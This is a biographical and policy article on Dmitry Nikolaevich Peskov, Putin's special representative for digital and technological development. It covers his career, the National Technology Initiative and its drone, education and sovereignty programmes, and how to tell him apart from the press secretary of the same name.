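# Dmitry Nikolaevich Peskov: his career in Russian technology policy and his forecasts

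## Who he is, his education and his work before 2011

Dmitry Nikolaevich Peskov (born 1975) is a Russian technology-policy official and futurist from Voronezh, in south-western Russia. Since July 2018 he has been President Vladimir Putin's special representative for digital and technological development, appointed by decree to act for the president on that subject. Peskov trained in political science and worked at a Moscow university in the 2000s before moving to state-backed development bodies.

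The first of these was the Agency for Strategic Initiatives (ASI), a non-profit that the Russian government founded in 2011 to promote business, skills and social projects. Putin chairs its supervisory board. Since 2011, Peskov has headed its Young Professionals direction, the division for skills, education and workforce policy.

He is also general director of the NTI Platform, the non-profit organisation that supports the National Technology Initiative (NTI). The NTI is a state programme to create new technology markets and make Russian companies leaders in them by 2035. It was still running in August 2026, when Putin called for wide everyday use of the technologies it had produced, according to RT's *Путин призвал шире внедрять решения НТИ в повседневную жизнь* (2026).

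### The other Dmitry Peskov

Most news stories about "Dmitry Peskov" concern Dmitry Sergeyevich Peskov, Putin's press secretary, who is much better known abroad than Dmitry Nikolaevich. Both men work for Putin and talk in public about artificial intelligence.

| | Special representative | Press secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Patronymic | Nikolaevich | Sergeyevich |
| Born | 1975, Voronezh | 1967, Moscow |
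| First degree | Voronezh State University, 1998 | Institute of Asian and African Countries, Moscow State University, 1989 |
| Training | Political science | History and Eastern studies |
| Early career | University administration from 2000 | Diplomat, with two postings to Ankara; presidential press service from 2000 |
| Present office | Special representative since July 2018; general director of the NTI Platform | Press secretary since May 2012; also a deputy chief of staff in the presidential administration |

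Readers can tell the two men apart by patronymic, the middle name that Russians take from their father's first name. The membership list of the Russian Geographical Society's Media Council, for example, gives "Dmitry Sergeevich Peskov" and both of the press secretary's offices. But news reports seldom print patronymics, and Russian headlines often give only the surname, so the reader has to look for the speaker's office, which is usually in the first sentence or two.

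In Russian, the press secretary's title is *press-sekretar* and this Peskov's is *spetspredstavitel* (special representative). English versions of his title vary more. He is "Special Representative of the President" on the speaker page *Dmitry Peskov* from WorldSkills, which runs international vocational skills competitions. The Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, which administers Russia's internet domains, uses "special presidential representative" in *The value of connectivity is much higher than that of alienation*, a notice of an interview he gave to its director. The state news agency TASS has used "special envoy", in a dispatch on his prediction that drones with AI would make the Russian drone market grow several times over each year. TASS calls the press secretary "Presidential Spokesman".

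### Who said what about AI in 2026

In July 2026 the two men spoke on related subjects within ten days of each other. The special representative made the remarks of 17 July. The headline of Vesti's *Песков рассказал о роли человека в новой реальности ИИ* ("Peskov spoke about the role of the human in the new reality of AI") includes only his surname, but the opening paragraph includes both his titles. Speaking at the National Centre "Russia" in Moscow, he said that the world was dividing into layers according to people's access to AI models and their skill in commanding them. He accused the American and Chinese governments of investing in a new caste system when they restrict access to the most advanced models. He also argued that education should raise creators who take responsibility for their decisions, not mere operators of technology.

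The press secretary spoke on 27 July at Territoriya Smyslov, a national youth forum outside Moscow. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Информационные технологии должны быть суверенными, заявил Песков* (2026) ("Information technologies must be sovereign, Peskov said") could easily mislead, since digital technology is the special representative's official subject, but the article identifies the speaker as the press secretary. The remarks also fit his job, since they are mostly about media and persuasion. He wanted Russia to have its own tools for "producing meanings" and its own channels for distributing information, and he wanted that information to hold people's interest and win their trust.

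Less than an hour later the same agency, RIA Novosti, published a second item from the forum, *Россия входит в число лидеров по развитию нейросетей, заявил Песков* (2026), in which the press secretary put Russia among the top five countries in neural networks and said that it would narrow the gap with the United States. A technology representative might well have made the same claim, so this time only the speaker's job title shows that he was the press secretary.

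Two statements from October are also the press secretary's. On 2 October he said that staff of the presidential administration do not use AI to prepare reports for Putin, according to the summary of Vedomosti's *Песков ответил, пользуются ли в администрации президента ИИ для докладов Путину* (2026). On 14 October he told journalists that a number of countries were trying to turn AI into a weapon and that Russia had to be ready for this. He added that the technology does a great deal of good and that Russia should not give it up. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Песков констатировал стремление ряда стран к использованию ИИ в качестве оружия* (2026) identifies him as press secretary in its first paragraph. The occasion also suggests this, because he was briefing reporters before Putin's meeting on cybersecurity, which is routine work for a spokesman.

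On 21 August the business daily Vedomosti ran the headline "Peskov: the new generation must learn to 'tame' artificial intelligence". According to the summary of Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026), young people should not "surrender" to AI but learn to manage it and use it to make fundamentally new things. This item is harder to attribute because neither the headline nor the summary gives Peskov's office or patronymic.

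The August remark is probably the special representative's. It resembles what he had said about education five weeks earlier, and the newspaper filed it under technology but filed the press secretary's October remarks under politics. Both clues are weak, because the press secretary also speaks to young audiences about such subjects, and a newspaper might file either man's comments on AI under technology. TASS reported that in a lecture at the same youth forum, called Terra Scientia in English, the press secretary warned that fake news would grow more sophisticated and gave neural networks that alter pictures as his example. It would be unsafe to quote the August remark as the special representative's without a report that identifies the speaker by office.

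Confusing the two men can also make it seem that one man changed his mind. In December 2020 the special representative told reporters that he saw no possibility of AI rivalling humans "at least within the next 70-100 years". The headline of TASS's *AI unlikely to match human intellect within next 70 years* (2020) identifies him only as an "expert". In February 2026 the press secretary told TASS in an interview that AI would "never replace humans" and never become conscious, because only living things can have consciousness. A reader who attributed both statements to one man would conclude that he had dropped his time limit and settled on "never", when the press secretary was stating a conviction about what a machine can be rather than revising the special representative's dated forecast of AI's abilities.

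### Education

The fullest account of Peskov's life before 2011 is a one-paragraph biography, *Dmitry PESKOV* (March 2016), from the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in China. It omits his patronymic, but it clearly describes this Peskov because it lists him as director of the Young Professionals direction at ASI.

This text is the only source used here for his birth in Voronezh in 1975, both of his degrees and all of his jobs before ASI. Speakers or their offices usually supply such biographies, so it is good evidence of how Peskov presented his career in 2016. It is weaker evidence for the exact names of his degrees, which someone had to translate into English.

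Peskov graduated from Voronezh State University in 1998, "majoring in political youth movements", according to the biography. That is narrow for a first degree, so it was probably his specialisation or thesis topic within a broader subject that the biography leaves out.

He received a master's degree in 1999. His Boao Forum biography names both the University of Manchester and the political sciences faculty of the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences for what appears to be a single degree, which suggests a joint programme. The biography does not mention him living or studying in England. His subject was probably political science, judging by the faculty's name.

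### MGIMO, Metaver and the Exhibition Centre

From 2000 Peskov worked at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the Russian Foreign Ministry's university. Many Russian diplomats studied there, which is another reason readers may confuse him with the press secretary, who was a diplomat in the 1990s but took his degree at Moscow State University.

At MGIMO, Peskov was in charge of strategic development, served as director of innovations and led the Center for Internet Policy. The biography gives the year he started there but no dates for the separate posts, so it is unclear in what order he held them or whether they overlapped.

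The Center for Internet Policy is the more relevant entry for his later career because it is the earliest sign of a professional interest in digital policy, well over a decade before that became his official subject. The Boao Forum biography lists no publications and doesn't describe the centre's staff or research, so it is hard to judge how deep this interest went or what Peskov thought about the internet and politics at the time.

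He also founded Metaver, an organisation for "new formats of education" that would follow the "principles of venture economy". In a venture economy, investors fund many young companies, knowing that most will fail and hoping that a few will grow very large. The phrase might mean that Metaver treated educational projects as investments of this kind, or equally that it taught people how to start companies. The biography includes no founding date, no courses and no information about what became of Metaver. It lists Metaver after his MGIMO posts and before an entry for 2009, so the best guess is that he founded it in the 2000s.

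In 2009 Peskov became head of strategic research at the All-Russian Exhibition Centre, the company that then ran the large Soviet-era exhibition park in northern Moscow now again called VDNKh. The biography does not give the subject of his research there or the date he left. He sat on the company's board of directors in 2013 and 2014.

Peskov came to technology policy after studying politics, holding planning posts and working on an education venture. These entries include no qualification in engineering or computing and no job at a technology company. His first job at ASI, in 2011, was also in education and skills.

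## Running the Young Professionals direction and building the National Technology Initiative

Peskov's Young Professionals division at ASI covered vocational students, university students and people in their first jobs. It dealt with what they learned and whether employers needed it.

The division's most visible work was on Russia's part in WorldSkills, whose competitions give young welders, cooks and programmers timed practical tasks. Russia joined in 2012. Peskov's own role is easy to overstate because the organisation that ran the Russian competitions, the Young Professionals Union (WorldSkills Russia), shared its name with his division. The union's general director was Robert Urazov, according to HSE, a Moscow university that signed a cooperation agreement with it. Peskov's Boao Forum biography lists him only as a member of the union.

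By July 2019, shortly before Kazan hosted the world competition, the movement had grown large enough to open its youth forum to 1,500 prize-winners and top exam scorers from more than 50 regions, according to WorldSkills Kazan 2019's *National Youth Forum of the leaders of the “Young Professionals” (WorldSkills Russia)* (2019). Its "demonstration exams", in which students carry out tasks from their trade, probably mattered more than its competitions, because they could bring the WorldSkills approach to colleges that would never send anyone to a championship. In 2021 Alexander Bugaev, the first deputy education minister, called the movement an important step towards changing vocational education, as India Education Diary's *Alexander Bugaev* reported. But he was speaking at the movement's own national championship, and his approval doesn't show how well students were trained.

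Peskov also led a working group of the National Council for professional qualifications, a body under the president. The group's task was to support good practice in developing qualifications, meaning formal descriptions of what a worker in a given job must know and be able to do.

The Atlas of New Professions, a catalogue of jobs that its compilers expect new technologies to create, is related to this work. The NTI Platform's annual report for 2022 lists it among the NTI's talent programmes, along with WorldSkills. This links the Atlas to an organisation that Peskov ran, but does not show that he wrote or edited it.

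His responsibility for the "Boiling Points" is clearer, at least from the end of 2018, when he became head of the NTI Platform. These are shared spaces where local groups, universities and companies hold lectures and work in teams. According to the Platform's annual report for 2019, there were 88 at the end of that year, against a target of 50. By 2022 there were 156. The Platform counted 18,068 events in the spaces in 2019, but only 8,880 in its table of performance targets. The lower figure apparently leaves out events with fewer than ten participants, which would be about half of the total.

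### How a proposal becomes a state programme

ASI cannot issue regulations or assign federal money, but with Putin chairing its board it can put proposals before people who can do both.

In 2020 the agency's ideas forum collected 14,768 ideas and cut them to 300, according to the Platform's 2020 annual report. At the 2022 forum, nine NTI companies had projects in the top 100, and two of them, ROBBO and Element, presented educational projects to Putin. The president can then instruct the government to act on an idea, and ministries have to write the rules and find the money.

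The NTI took a similar route. Evgeny Kuznetsov, then deputy head of the Russian Venture Company (RVC), told Konstantinov (2015) in *Get into the future* that the idea came out of expert discussions in 2014 and that ASI developed and promoted it. RVC is a state company that invests in young technology firms. Putin announced the NTI in his 2014 annual address, and ASI and RVC began to carry it out. The government issued rules for it in October 2015 and replaced them in April 2016 with a fuller set and a budget.

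Kuznetsov did not name Peskov as the author of the idea. The NTI's booklet *100+ продуктов Национальной технологической инициативы* ("100+ products of the National Technology Initiative"), which covers the programme's position at the end of 2017, is better evidence of Peskov's standing. It opens with statements from Andrei Belousov, then an aide to the president; Alexander Povalko, the head of RVC; and Peskov, as director of the ASI division. Peskov wrote that the NTI was growing companies with an "NTI genome". These companies would work in both the physical and digital worlds and prefer networks to hierarchies, and their engineers would talk to each other without managers in between.

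### The case for starting from markets

Earlier Russian programmes had usually started with an invention and then looked for someone to use it. Kuznetsov wanted to start with what a future market would need. He also complained that old industries such as aircraft manufacturing won state money because they had lobbyists, while new ones had only entrepreneurs.

Igor Agamirzyan, then RVC's general director, set out the economic argument in *Вызов 2035* ("Challenge 2035", 2016), a collection of essays and science fiction by him and colleagues. A new industry, he argued, begins with a "garage" stage, when a small firm can still become a world leader because no technical standard exists. Then one product sets the standard, the leaders buy up their rivals, and newcomers can survive only in niches. Russia missed the garage stage in personal computers. It did better with the internet, but Yandex and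 Mail.ru became national rather than global leaders. He concluded that Russia should aim at consumer markets that had no standard yet.

This is a good reason to enter a market early, but it does little to explain how officials and experts can tell, twenty years ahead, which markets will exist. To predict this, the NTI used foresight, a form of structured group forecasting in which participants place expected events, threats and choices on a shared map or timeline.

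In 2015 ASI used the method on the "Foresight Fleet", a voyage with about 600 participants who worked on a list of nine markets. All nine names ended in "Net" because the organisers assumed future markets would work as networks of people and small producers. The participants voted for NeuroNet, the market for links between brains and machines, as the most promising. Kuznetsov hoped it would soon lead to sensors that detect drowsy drivers, and later to telepathic communication. Such a vote can build agreement among people who will have to work together, but it is weak evidence of future demand.

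The Russian investigative outlet IStories has traced the NTI's style to another source, the "methodologists", who follow the Soviet philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky. Its *Who and How Involves Russian Startups in Defense Order Work* (2025) compares the NTI's many diagrams and group exercises with theirs. The methodologists model an activity as a diagram, act it out in a "game" and then discuss their choices. Peskov has spoken at their conferences, and Andrei Siling, the executive director of the NTI Platform, teaches a course on methodology. These contacts make some influence likely, but they do not show that foresight itself came from Shchedrovitsky.

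### From forecast to funded project

Government Decree No. 317 of 18 April 2016 turned the approach into a procedure:

1. ASI holds expert sessions, including foresight, and proposes markets and members for the working groups.
2. An interdepartmental group under the president's council on economic modernisation approves the members and commissions a roadmap.
3. The working group writes the roadmap with interested organisations and ministries. It has to cover products, regulation, education, professional communities and organisational support, with measurable targets and a financial plan.
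4. RVC, as the NTI's "project office", sends the draft to the responsible ministry, which has 30 days to agree it with other ministries. If they object, the working group revises it. Outside experts can review a draft that ministries still dispute, and the presidium of the president's council takes the final decision.
5. Companies and other organisations propose projects that carry out the roadmap. One ground for support is that the market would not deliver the result in an acceptable time. Others are novelty and the need to coordinate several industries.
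6. RVC monitors the projects, and the interdepartmental group can propose changes to the roadmap.

The decree transferred 8 billion roubles for 2016 to the Ministry of Education and Science, which would pass the money to projects through RVC.

The time limits for a disputed roadmap add up to about 100 days, not counting the wait for meetings. Kuznetsov had told Konstantinov that Russia suffered from having three controllers for every worker, and the NTI had the same problem.

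Few of the ideas submitted to the NTI became approved projects. By the end of 2017 its working groups had received 1,031 ideas, and its project committee had considered 248 projects and approved 85. Of those, 32 had gained final approval, with about 9 billion roubles between them. A separate state fund for small innovative firms had supported another 258 projects with about 4 billion roubles. In AutoNet, the market for connected and self-driving vehicles, the working group had considered 90 projects, and one was under way.

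It is doubtful that the NTI's selection was reliable in those first years, even though a low pass rate can be a sign of careful selection, because its own list of unfinished tasks included building a pool of expert reviewers and ensuring the quality of their reviews. The list also included helping companies after approval and deciding what role the roadmaps should play in state planning.

### AeroNet as an example

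AeroNet is the NTI's market for drones and the services around them. Its main problem in 2017 was legal, because companies could not obtain an operator's certificate for commercial work with drones, and no procedure existed for flying them by sight below 150 metres. As a result, even a manufacturer with a working drone could not legally sell its services.

By the end of 2022 the NTI's AeroNet centres had drafted 18 regulatory and technical documents, and the authorities had approved airworthiness standards for drones of up to 5,400 kilograms. The NTI was also supporting a traffic-information system for drones, a network of service centres, a heavy cargo drone and a digital test range. Fourteen of its 24 university and research "competence centres" had drone projects.

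Peskov wrote in the 2022 annual report that the NTI should concentrate on drones for the next two or three years. He said the aim was to create an air logistics system, not just to produce aircraft. The targets for 2030 were to have at least 1,500 heavy Russian civilian drones in operation and to train at least 100,000 new specialists a year. For comparison, University 20.35, the NTI's training organisation, reported that 428 people had learned drone skills in its courses in 11 regions.

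As part of AeroNet, the Yekaterinburg company Future Lab was developing Kanatokhod, a drone that inspects and repairs live power lines. The company received 300 million roubles from the federal budget and 150 million from the state development corporation VEB.RF, according to IStories. In return, the NTI became a co-owner in 2022 and later held 54%. Future Lab expected its first customers to be the Russian grid operator Rosseti and electricity companies in Saudi Arabia and Dubai.

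The company attracted few civilian customers. IStories found only two government contracts in its history, one of them a research contract with Rosseti. Yet its revenue rose from 22 million to 317 million roubles in 2023. At an NTI forum late that year, a Future Lab representative described the Russian market as "drones for the special military operation and drones for education", and added that education was not what had allowed the company to start serial production.

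IStories linked Future Lab to an academy that trains military drone operators and makes drones for dropping ammunition and laying mines. The academy's two models look identical to Future Lab's Mukha and Muravey, and Future Lab mentions the academy on its website. IStories could not establish how many drones went to the front. In November 2024, Future Lab said it made about one hundred drones a month in total.

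Future Lab was a success if judged by serial production, but not by the NTI's original test, since the planned product was for power companies and the planned markets included foreign ones. Agamirzyan had written in 2016 that armed forces now borrow technology from civilian markets. Public money had paid for Future Lab's civilian development, but wartime demand made the company grow.

### University 20.35, the Islands and the Archipelago

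The NTI also needed people to found and staff its companies. In 2017 it chose University 20.35 as one of its first education projects. The university offers lectures, online courses and programmes for new ventures in fields such as AI, drones and the green economy. By 2019 Peskov chaired its supervisory board.

The "Islands" were short, intensive gatherings where participants studied and formed project teams. In 2019, "Island 10-22" and the "Winter Island" each had about 1,500 participants. The winter event included 33 accelerators (organisations that coach new companies).

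In 2020 the organisers expanded the format into "Archipelago 20.35", which concentrated on AI projects. It drew 16,200 individual applications, and 4,600 people took part in the training. The programme admitted 797 of the 1,787 teams that entered the selection. The teams completed more than 2,000 business tasks, from market research to first versions of products, and negotiated with more than 300 potential customers.

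Peskov wrote in the 2020 report that the event had proved his organisation's model for creating technology teams on a mass scale. The figures show only that the organisers could recruit and train hundreds of teams at once. The 797 teams had 300 potential customers among them, fewer than one for every two teams. Proving that the model worked would require knowing how many teams were still in business, with paying customers, a few years later.

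### Peskov's posts

The government created the NTI Platform by an order of 3 November 2018. Its founders were ASI and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, which acted for the state. The platform was meant to provide "non-financial" support by finding people, helping them form teams and referring them to organisations with money. The founders appointed Peskov general director on 29 December 2018, five months after he became special representative. He also kept his ASI division, and a photo caption by Bagandov (2023), in *SPIEF-2023. Architecture of Sky Development*, still lists him in all three posts in June 2023.

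Before that, he had sat on several company boards. His Boao Forum biography is from March 2016, so it does not show when he left the two later seats.

| Organisation | Peskov's position | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| United Aircraft Corporation, the state aircraft manufacturer | Board member | 2013–2014 |
| Institute for Continuing Training in Machinery and Instrumentation | Board member | 2013–2014 |
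| Aeroflot, the national airline | Board member | From 2014, still there in March 2016 |
| Russian Venture Company | Board member | From 2015, still there in March 2016 |
| NTI Platform | General director | From 29 December 2018 |
| University 20.35 | Chair of the supervisory board | In post in 2019 |

The RVC seat is the most relevant to the NTI because, a month after the biography's date, the government put RVC in charge of the programme's projects and subsidies. ASI, Peskov's employer, prepared proposals for the NTI's markets and working groups.

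At the end of 2020 the government gave his organisation, the Platform, some of the project office's functions, including those for roadmaps. In May 2022 it temporarily gave the Platform's supervisory board powers that had belonged to the interdepartmental group, such as approving the members of working groups. Peskov sat on that board but did not chair it.

By 2022 a separate body, the NTI Foundation (also known as the NTI Fund), was financing projects and checking how they were carried out. Its general director was Vadim Medvedev. The Platform's report for that year lists Peskov's other offices beside his name but none at the foundation, so it remains unconfirmed whether or when he chaired the foundation's council.

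### Spending, results and criticism

The NTI had received 50 billion roubles from the federal budget by 2021, and private businesses provided another 50 billion, according to IStories. The reporters calculated from tax-service data that NTI organisations received more than 30 billion roubles in targeted contributions in 2022 and 2023.

The official goals were for high-technology business to make up as much as half of the Russian economy by 2035 and for the NTI to add up to 1.1 percentage points to annual growth. The Platform reported that 3,158 "NTI companies" had revenue of more than 600 billion roubles in 2020. This is poor evidence of what the programme achieved, because the definition included firms that worked in one of its fields without its support. The 730 companies that the NTI had supported reported export revenue of more than 20 billion roubles, a more useful figure for a programme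 aimed at world markets, though some might have exported as much without help.

In its first ratings of technological maturity, the Platform assessed 5,218 companies. It gave 37 the top grade, 871 the middle grade and 3,405 the lowest. The rest received no grade.

Some of the Platform's other figures should be treated with caution. Its 2019 report lists nine new markets as launched that year, including AeroNet and AutoNet, but the president's council had approved AutoNet's roadmap in June 2016. The same report gives two different totals for media mentions of the NTI that year, 43,211 and 45,951. The Platform's performance targets included media mentions, registered users and visitors, which are easier to meet than targets for sales abroad.

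After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Peskov made technological sovereignty the main aim, meaning a country's ability to make or control the technologies it depends on. According to the 2022 report, Russia's weakness in hardware had created a critical dependence on foreign products that the country could not overcome in the foreseeable future.

IStories published the most detailed criticism of the results. Besides Future Lab, it identified other NTI-backed companies that worked for the military. One was Integral Robotic Technologies, from Bashkortostan, whose chief engineer had spoken in 2022 of a drone for oil and gas, farming and forestry. According to a report that IStories cited, at least a third of the drones the company was making by 2025 were attack models. Neither the NTI nor the two companies had answered the reporters' questions by publication.

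Peskov's overlapping posts also led to transactions that needed special approval. In April 2019 the Platform's supervisory board had to vote on a donation of 50 million roubles to University 20.35, because Peskov ran the Platform and chaired the university's board. It approved the donation. In 2022 it approved a loan to the university that exceeded a tenth of the Platform's annual budget and in which some members of the Platform's management had a conflict of interest. The Platform disclosed both deals and followed the approval procedure, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

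Independent auditors accepted the Platform's accounts for 2019. Its internal audit commission, which was chaired by ASI's finance director and in which a Treasury official took part, found no significant violations for 2021. The commission did not examine 2022. The Platform said this was because a new charter, adopted by the supervisory board in July 2023, no longer included the commission among its governing bodies. The Platform still had an outside auditor for its accounts.

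The Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit body, reviewed state support for innovation as a whole in 2019–2023. It criticised duplicated measures, a lack of transparency and funding that disproportionately favoured technology leaders, according to *₽165.4bn on innovation and performance is 'below average'*, a summary by the investment company KAMA FLOW. The summary does not single out the NTI. Evgeny Borisov, a KAMA FLOW partner, agreed with the auditors and said that young teams and university projects were missing out, but he defended grants as necessary.

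## Presidential special representative for digital and technological development

Peskov's appointment as special representative became public on Tuesday 10 July 2018, while he was running ASI's Young Professionals division.

### What the office can do

The number and terms of the decree appointing him are unconfirmed, including whether the post is paid and whether it comes with staff, a budget or any power to give orders.

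Peskov may have relied on his ASI division and, from the end of 2018, the NTI Platform for staff, judging by the decree for another special representative. Putin assigned the duties of representative for international cooperation in information security to Artur Lyukmanov as director of a Foreign Ministry department, according to Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry's Int'l Info Security Dept head Lyukmanov appointed presidential envoy*. Lyukmanov presumably relied on that department for staff.

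Other officials were formally responsible for digital policy. In May 2018 Putin had added digital development to the communications ministry's work and created a tenth deputy prime minister post, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Order to Restructure Government Ministries* (2018). One deputy prime minister now dealt specifically with digitalisation and communications. The ministry, under Konstantin Noskov, monitored the Digital Economy programme, which ran from October 2018 to the end of 2024.

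The programme's official "passport" of June 2019 lists Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as "curator", the cabinet member who supervises the programme. A later presentation lists Dmitry Chernyshenko as curator and Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, as head. The government also had its own commission on digital development, under Government Resolution No. 1065 of September 2018.

Chernyshenko took charge of digital policy again on 30 October 2026, according to Vesti's *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России* (2026). He replaced Dmitry Grigorenko, who had left the government. His remit covers the digital development of public administration (except inspection and oversight), the conditions for digital change in industry and social services, and state policy on introducing and using AI.

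Peskov is not known to have any comparable authority over ministries. His influence probably depends on his access to Putin and on the organisations he runs.

He also seems to have had no leading role in the presidential commission on AI that Putin set up in February 2026. Its co-chairs were Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Putin, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard to newly created* (2026). Meduza also named the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service and the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, among the members, but not Peskov. The list may be incomplete, so he could still be an ordinary member.

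### His first statement on the internet

On the day of the announcement, Peskov said that, as far as he knew, Russia "did not take any major prohibitive moves" and would not take any in the near future (TASS, *Putin’s new digital development envoy assures Russia not planning to restrict Internet*). He added that the bills in the Digital Economy programme contained nothing prohibitive, and that those on data, biometric identification and digital currencies were meant to open up opportunities for companies.

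The claim about the past was wrong, since Russia had blocked the professional network LinkedIn in November 2016. The next year, an order from Putin gave the government six months to revise its strategy for policing online media and aimed to limit users' anonymity, according to *Putin's New Executive Order Cracks Down on Internet Media and Online Anonymity*, in The Moscow Times. In April 2018, less than three months before Peskov spoke, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking the messaging service Telegram.

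Putin dismissed his internet adviser, German Klimenko, in June 2018. In *Who Was German Klimenko and What Does His Dismissal Mean*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, saw "no reason" to expect the crackdown on digital rights to ease. Among other examples, it cited a bill to fine companies up to 50 million roubles for spreading "fake news".

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
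| March 2019 | Putin signs laws against "fake news" and online disrespect for the state |
| May 2019 | Putin signs the "sovereign internet" law, most of which takes effect in November |
| June 2020 | Roskomnadzor lifts the block on Telegram |
| March 2022 | Roskomnadzor blocks Facebook, Twitter and Instagram |
| August 2025 | Roskomnadzor restricts calls on WhatsApp and Telegram |

Peskov's July 2018 forecast failed within a year. The sovereign internet law made operators install equipment that lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter traffic centrally. Supporters presented the law as protection in case other countries cut Russia off, so Peskov could have argued that it was not meant to prohibit anything. But Roskomnadzor could also use the equipment against particular services, and in March 2021 it slowed down Twitter. The blocks of 2022 and later are weaker evidence against the forecast,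 because "the near future" hardly covers events more than three years away.

The sentence TASS quoted was about Russia as a whole, but he may have meant only the Digital Economy bills, which were closest to his new job. That narrower claim would be easier to defend. It is unclear whether he has ever explained the statement.

### Visits to Tatarstan and St Petersburg

On 29 November 2018 Peskov met the president of Tatarstan, Rustam Minnikhanov, and the regional minister for information technology, Roman Shaykhutdinov, in Kazan, the capital. Tatarstan is a republic on the Volga with a large technology sector. According to its government, they discussed how to coordinate work on digitalising the economy and social services, and how to achieve the "technological breakthrough" that Putin had called for in March. The government's notice of the meeting mentions no agreement, funding or deadline.

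He also visited Innopolis, a new town near Kazan built for IT companies. The Government of Tatarstan's *Special Representative of the Russian President on Digital and Technological Development* (2018) describes a tour of the technology park that included Schneider Electric's development offices and the Open Mobile Platform, a Russian software company. The visitors rode in a driverless Yandex taxi and saw the university.

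Alexander Povalko went with him to Innopolis. The notice lists Povalko as head of the media group RosBusinessConsulting, but he was the head of RVC. Someone probably confused the Russian abbreviations RVK and RBK. If so, the visitors were the two officials most closely tied to the NTI, and the trip would have been useful for that programme as well as for the president's digital agenda.

Peskov's visits to Peter the Great St Petersburg Polytechnic University also had two purposes. On 25 February 2020 he looked at what the university's Boiling Point space had done in its first four months and met Alexey Borovkov, who ran both it and the university's NTI centre. The university's notice, *Дмитрий Песков посетил «Точку кипения – Политех Санкт-Петербург»* (2020), introduces him as special representative and as an ASI director.

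He spent much of his second visit, on 31 January 2023, on unmanned vehicles, according to the university's *Политех посетил специальный представитель президента РФ* (2023). The first vehicle was Katamaran-K, a catamaran that the university had built with the company OSK-Tekhnologii to study the environment in enclosed waters. Peskov asked how its Black Sea trials had gone and where people would use it.

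Next he saw Piligrim, a control centre for flights and unmanned transport. Its software plans routes for single vehicles or groups on land, in the air, and on or under water. Peskov advised the developers to enter a technology competition for finding people lost in the wild. He also suggested improvements to the sensors in a system for monitoring municipal services.

The university's engineers then showed him a tool that moves engineering data from Teamcenter, a Siemens system used by many large Russian manufacturers, to a Russian platform called CML-Bench. The tool was a practical example of technological sovereignty. The NTI centre reported 1,131 trained specialists, 54 licence agreements and about 472 million roubles in earned income for 2022.

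During the visit, Peskov asked questions, gave advice and pointed engineers to a competition. The university mentions no order or funding decision by him. The visit fits the idea of an envoy who connects people, though the university, as host, would be unlikely to publicize a refusal or a dispute.

### Drone policy

Drones became one of Peskov's main subjects in the same period. He had just made them the NTI's priority, and in June 2023 he took part in a session called "Architecture of Sky Development" at the St Petersburg economic forum. Bagandov's photograph shows him there with Moscow's head of industrial policy, Vladislav Ovchinsky, and Igor Kalganov, general director of the IT company T1 Group.

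That month the government approved a strategy for unmanned aviation up to 2030, and in 2024 it started a national project on drones. Peskov had pressed for many of the same things, such as large numbers of civilian drones and mass training of specialists. It is hard to tell how much of the strategy came from him. The NTI had been drafting technical rules for drones for years, so it probably contributed to at least the regulatory parts.

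By 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak was the senior official speaking for the government on drones. In August he told a government council that Russia was continuing to develop its own unmanned aircraft systems, according to RIA Novosti's *Новак рассказал о развитии российских беспилотных авиасистем* (2026).

Getting permission to fly drones has been a harder problem than supplying them. It was already the main obstacle for the NTI's drone companies in 2017, and on 5 December 2026 Putin still described it as the key issue for developing drones, according to Moskva 24's *Путин назвал разрешение полетов ключевой темой для развития беспилотников* (2026). The war has made the problem harder because the authorities now also have to tell delivery drones from attacking ones.

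### The technological sovereignty model

The *Technological Sovereignty Model* (2025) is a set of diagrams and tables for working out which technologies a state needs to control and how far it already controls them. It has no named author. Its last page directs readers to a website on the NTI's domain, so it comes from the programme that Peskov's Platform supports. It develops the aim he set for the NTI in 2022. He may have led or commissioned the work, but his authorship is unconfirmed.

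The compilers begin by arguing that American, European and Chinese lists of important technologies do not assess what each technology does for sovereignty. They dismiss the charts of consulting firms such as Gartner as marketing tools. They also say that Russia's own ministries copy outdated approaches "uncritically". In their view, a Russian method should concentrate on critical technologies and be clear and attractive to friendly countries.

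Their method has three main steps:

1. Experts place technologies in a "periodic table". Each has a "valence", meaning how widely it penetrates other fields. The estimates cover 2020–2030.
2. The compilers match the state's goals to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs. Physical needs become energy, food and production, and the need for safety becomes the safety and health of citizens. Higher up are links with the rest of the world, international recognition and the development of civilisation.
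3. At each level they place the technologies they expect to matter most for sovereignty in 2030–2036, in nine groups. Separate models then cover particular industries, such as energy, space and drones.

Three levels describe how well Russia controls each technology. The best, "key", means that Russia can develop the next two or three generations itself, sell the results worldwide and influence international standards. "Chance" means that Russian platforms exist or are being built and leading companies have advanced products. "Crisis" means that there is no serious, systematic effort and the gap is widening.

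Five factors, each worth one to three points, support this judgement:

| Factor | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Many research centres, patents and papers | One to three centres, little growth in research | No specialised centres or patents |
| Equipment | Modern, at least 90% made at home | Needs modernising, between 25% and 90% made at home | No domestic equipment, or complete dependence on imports |
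| New materials | Full cycle of development and manufacture, with exports | Limited manufacture from imported raw materials | Total dependence on imports |
| Digitalisation | Own AI platforms and algorithms, with exports of digital products | Adapted foreign products, dependence on foreign algorithms | No AI of its own, unadapted foreign platforms |
| Personnel | Enough specialists to meet all demand | More than 70% of demand unmet, but improving | More than 90% of demand unmet |

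The scale has gaps. A country that trains 60% of the specialists it needs has too few to score three points but is far better off than the two-point description. Similarly, a country that makes 10% of its own equipment is below the range for two points but not completely dependent on imports.

A larger weakness is the reliance on opinion. The compilers acknowledge that the scores in the periodic table are expert judgements, given to illustrate which technologies matter most. Such scores are reasonable for starting a discussion but a weak basis for dividing public money, especially when experts may work in the fields they are scoring.

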